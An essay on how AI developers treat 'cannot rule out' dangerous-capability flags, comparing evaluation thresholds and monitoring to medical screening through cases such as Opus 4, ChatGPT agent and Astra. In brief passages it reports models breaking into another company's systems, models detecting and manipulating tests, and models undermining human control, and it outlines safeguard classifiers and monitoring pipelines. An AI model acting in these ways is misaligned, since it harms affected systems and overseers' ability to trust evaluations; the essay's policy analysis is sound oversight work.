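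When OpenAI's staff use a model, it can access the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI regards this access as a major change in risk. The reviews therefore resemble the rescreening of an ordinary use case after it gets new users or permissions. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI says it may stop training or hold back a release.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stronger set of safeguards than any of its earlier models had needed. Anthropic wrote in its report on the decision that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required these safeguards. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them, but Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests. Anthropic could no longer rule out the need, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

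The early tests had indicated a possible risk, and further examination had not ruled it out. Anthropic treated the failure to rule it out as a positive screening result.

The decision did not block the release, since Anthropic had begun preparing the safeguards in anticipation of such a model, but Anthropic still had to build and run them. Anthropic describes classifiers that block dangerous uses in real time and more powerful ones that search afterwards for attempts to get round the blocks. It also exempts some users from the blocks. A biologist without an exemption may be refused an answer to a harmless question.

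It remains unclear whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's current policy commits the company to maintain or improve them, but that doesn't show that Opus 4 had the dangerous capability. An absence of attacks wouldn't show that the model was harmless either, because the safeguards may have prevented attacks.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, though the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

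The label triggered extra safeguards, but the agent was still released to the public, as Opus 4 was. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent refused prompts that might be intended to help produce a bioweapon, and that other systems flagged potentially unsafe requests for experts to review.

Shortly before, OpenAI had placed an earlier model, o3, "below the High capability threshold", according to BGR. Yet an outside review, *ChatGPT Agent*, points out that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests. If the test scores settled the matter, either o3 would be a miss or the agent would be a false positive.

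The scores may not be conclusive, though. The agent could use a browser and run commands, which might help a novice in ways the tests did not measure. OpenAI may also have become less willing to accept the same uncertainty. We can't tell from either explanation whether the agent was dangerous.

In August 2025, OpenAI gave its next major model, the reasoning version of GPT-5, the same precautionary label and again said that it lacked definitive evidence.

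### When every model sets off the alarm

A first-stage test is *saturated* when every new model trips it. Suppose a developer's next ten models all do so, and some of them are dangerous. The test then has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. A flag multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by:

Sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 1 ÷ (1 − 0) = 1

The test doesn't change the odds that a model is dangerous, so experts who gave it a 20% chance beforehand should still give it 20% afterwards. By contrast, the broad intake screen multiplied the odds by a little over three.

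A nearly saturated test can still be useful for clearing models. Suppose it flags 99% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test, a flag raises that chance only to about 22%, but a clearance lowers it to about 2%. The developer loses this benefit when models get so capable that the test flags all of them.

If the test is saturated, all ten models may really be dangerous. The alarms would then be correct, but the test still couldn't show which models are more dangerous. If the second stage keeps ending inconclusively, as it did for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the share of flags that reviewers confirm can't show whether the alarms are correct or false.

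One response is to apply safeguards without waiting for test results. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though new models could pose a high risk, in an announcement largely about cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025). Similarly, a doctor may treat a patient without testing when the disease is likely enough. This approach makes sense if most new models would need the safeguards anyway, but the developer still needs a way to notice a model that requires stronger ones.

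### What developers changed in 2026

DeepMind's framework allows the company to update its alert threshold if experts find that a flagged model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. The company can also adjust the threshold, or test more often, if faster progress makes the safety buffer too small. Changing the threshold is a sensible way to fix a saturated test, but it is also a convenient way to dismiss an unwelcome flag. A developer that changes its threshold should therefore publish the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for the change.

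The April 2026 version also added "tracked capability levels", which cover harm that is significant but not severe. These let DeepMind apply proportionate safeguards earlier instead of relying on a single threshold.

Relying on a "strong argument" makes Anthropic less dependent on any particular test. The company says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, which is reasonable because tests go out of date so quickly. But outsiders can check a score against a published limit much more easily than they can judge an argument, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

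OpenAI has also moved towards safety arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on rewarding good results. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for the documents to amount to *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use.

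Raising an alarm's threshold can make it informative again. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity but not Critical. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. A model can reach that level by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and developing working attacks on them without human help. Sol had not set off this alarm, so the alarm was some evidence that Astra had stronger cyber capabilities than Sol.

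Before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and monitored every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had confirmed the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, its staff would have spent those 25 days working on a Critical model under weaker controls.

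OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company estimated that monitoring took computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. It took these measures partly because of the models' risk label and partly in response to a separate security incident, in which its models had broken into another company's systems.

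The monitoring is also a multi-stage screen. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. "Cannot rule out" therefore counts as positive here too, but with a deadline and a specific action.

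eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original framework obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. OpenAI's own announcement is milder. It promises an approach that builds on the framework and goes beyond it, and the company was still using the Critical threshold in September.

### Where the medical comparison breaks down

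The statistics of medical screening carry over poorly to AI models, but the order of the tests carries over well, and so does the practice of acting before a diagnosis is certain. For example, a hospital may isolate a patient with suspected tuberculosis while it waits for laboratory results.

Suppose a developer has built five dangerous models and its test flagged all five. The score interval used earlier puts the test's sensitivity between 57% and 100%. That range is too optimistic because it assumes the five results are independent. Successive models from one company share methods and data, so a weakness in the test could affect all of them.

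Dangerous capabilities also have no stable base rate. A clinic can often use last year's patients to estimate how common a disease will be this year. But new models are usually more capable than old ones, so the share of past models that were dangerous may greatly underestimate the chance that the next one is.

Misses can also be much worse. Suppose controls cost $50 million and would avoid a $100 billion loss if the model is dangerous. Under the earlier rule for choosing whether to use controls, they are worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds about one in 2,000. No developer could measure a probability that small from its own record of models. Developers have to estimate it by judging how an attack might happen and what obstacles the attacker would still face.

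A further difficulty is that, as Anthropic's policy acknowledges, models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

The developer also evaluates its own model. It chooses the tests, interprets the results and profits from the release. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new capability levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

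The other two companies have arranged some outside scrutiny. Anthropic requires an external review when its risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model can automate AI research. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

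Outside examiners would be most useful when a developer wants to clear a model that the first stage flagged, because that is when the developer's interests are most likely to conflict with its duties. A developer has little to gain from labelling a harmless model dangerous, unless it wants to advertise how powerful the model is.

### Should "cannot rule out" count as positive?

The main argument for acting before the evidence is conclusive is that waiting may mean learning from a disaster. OpenAI made this argument in 2025, when it rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent for the same reason and recommended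 it as a model for other developers.

Incentives are another good reason to count an unresolved flag as positive. A developer that wants to release quickly would do better by not investigating if the flag counted as negative. Counting it as positive gives the developer a reason to pay for the expensive tests, because it can remove the safeguards only if those tests clear the model.

Critics can reply that the label loses its meaning. One commenter discussing *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was merely treating as if it had. The confusion is understandable, because "cannot rule out" could describe a model with a 1% or a 60% chance of being dangerous, which may deserve quite different safeguards.

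A model reaches one of DeepMind's tracked levels when it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Whether a model meets this definition depends partly on the available evidence, so two equally capable models could be classified differently because the company had studied one of them more thoroughly.

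The objection about delay is stronger for Astra, where the precautions interrupted research, than for the two 2025 products, which reached the public, though with restrictions that may have inconvenienced legitimate researchers. If the later tests had cleared Astra, OpenAI would have kept restrictions in place for 25 days because of a false alarm. Those restrictions would still seem justified as a guard against a model that could break into well-defended systems by itself. Keeping them for a year, with no test planned that could lead to their removal, would be much harder to defend.

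On balance, an unresolved flag should trigger safeguards when missing a dangerous capability could be catastrophic, but the developer should not report it as a confirmed finding. It should publish "confirmed", "not ruled out" and "ruled out" as separate results. A "not ruled out" result should also include a rough probability, the evidence that would change the developer's assessment and a date for reassessment. OpenAI came close to this with Astra, whose label changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets" within a month. Biology is harder, because nobody can ethically test whether a novice could carry out a real attack. A biological flag may stay unresolved for years, and the developer should then justify the safeguards by weighing their drawbacks against the harm they could prevent, instead of implying that a definite answer is coming.
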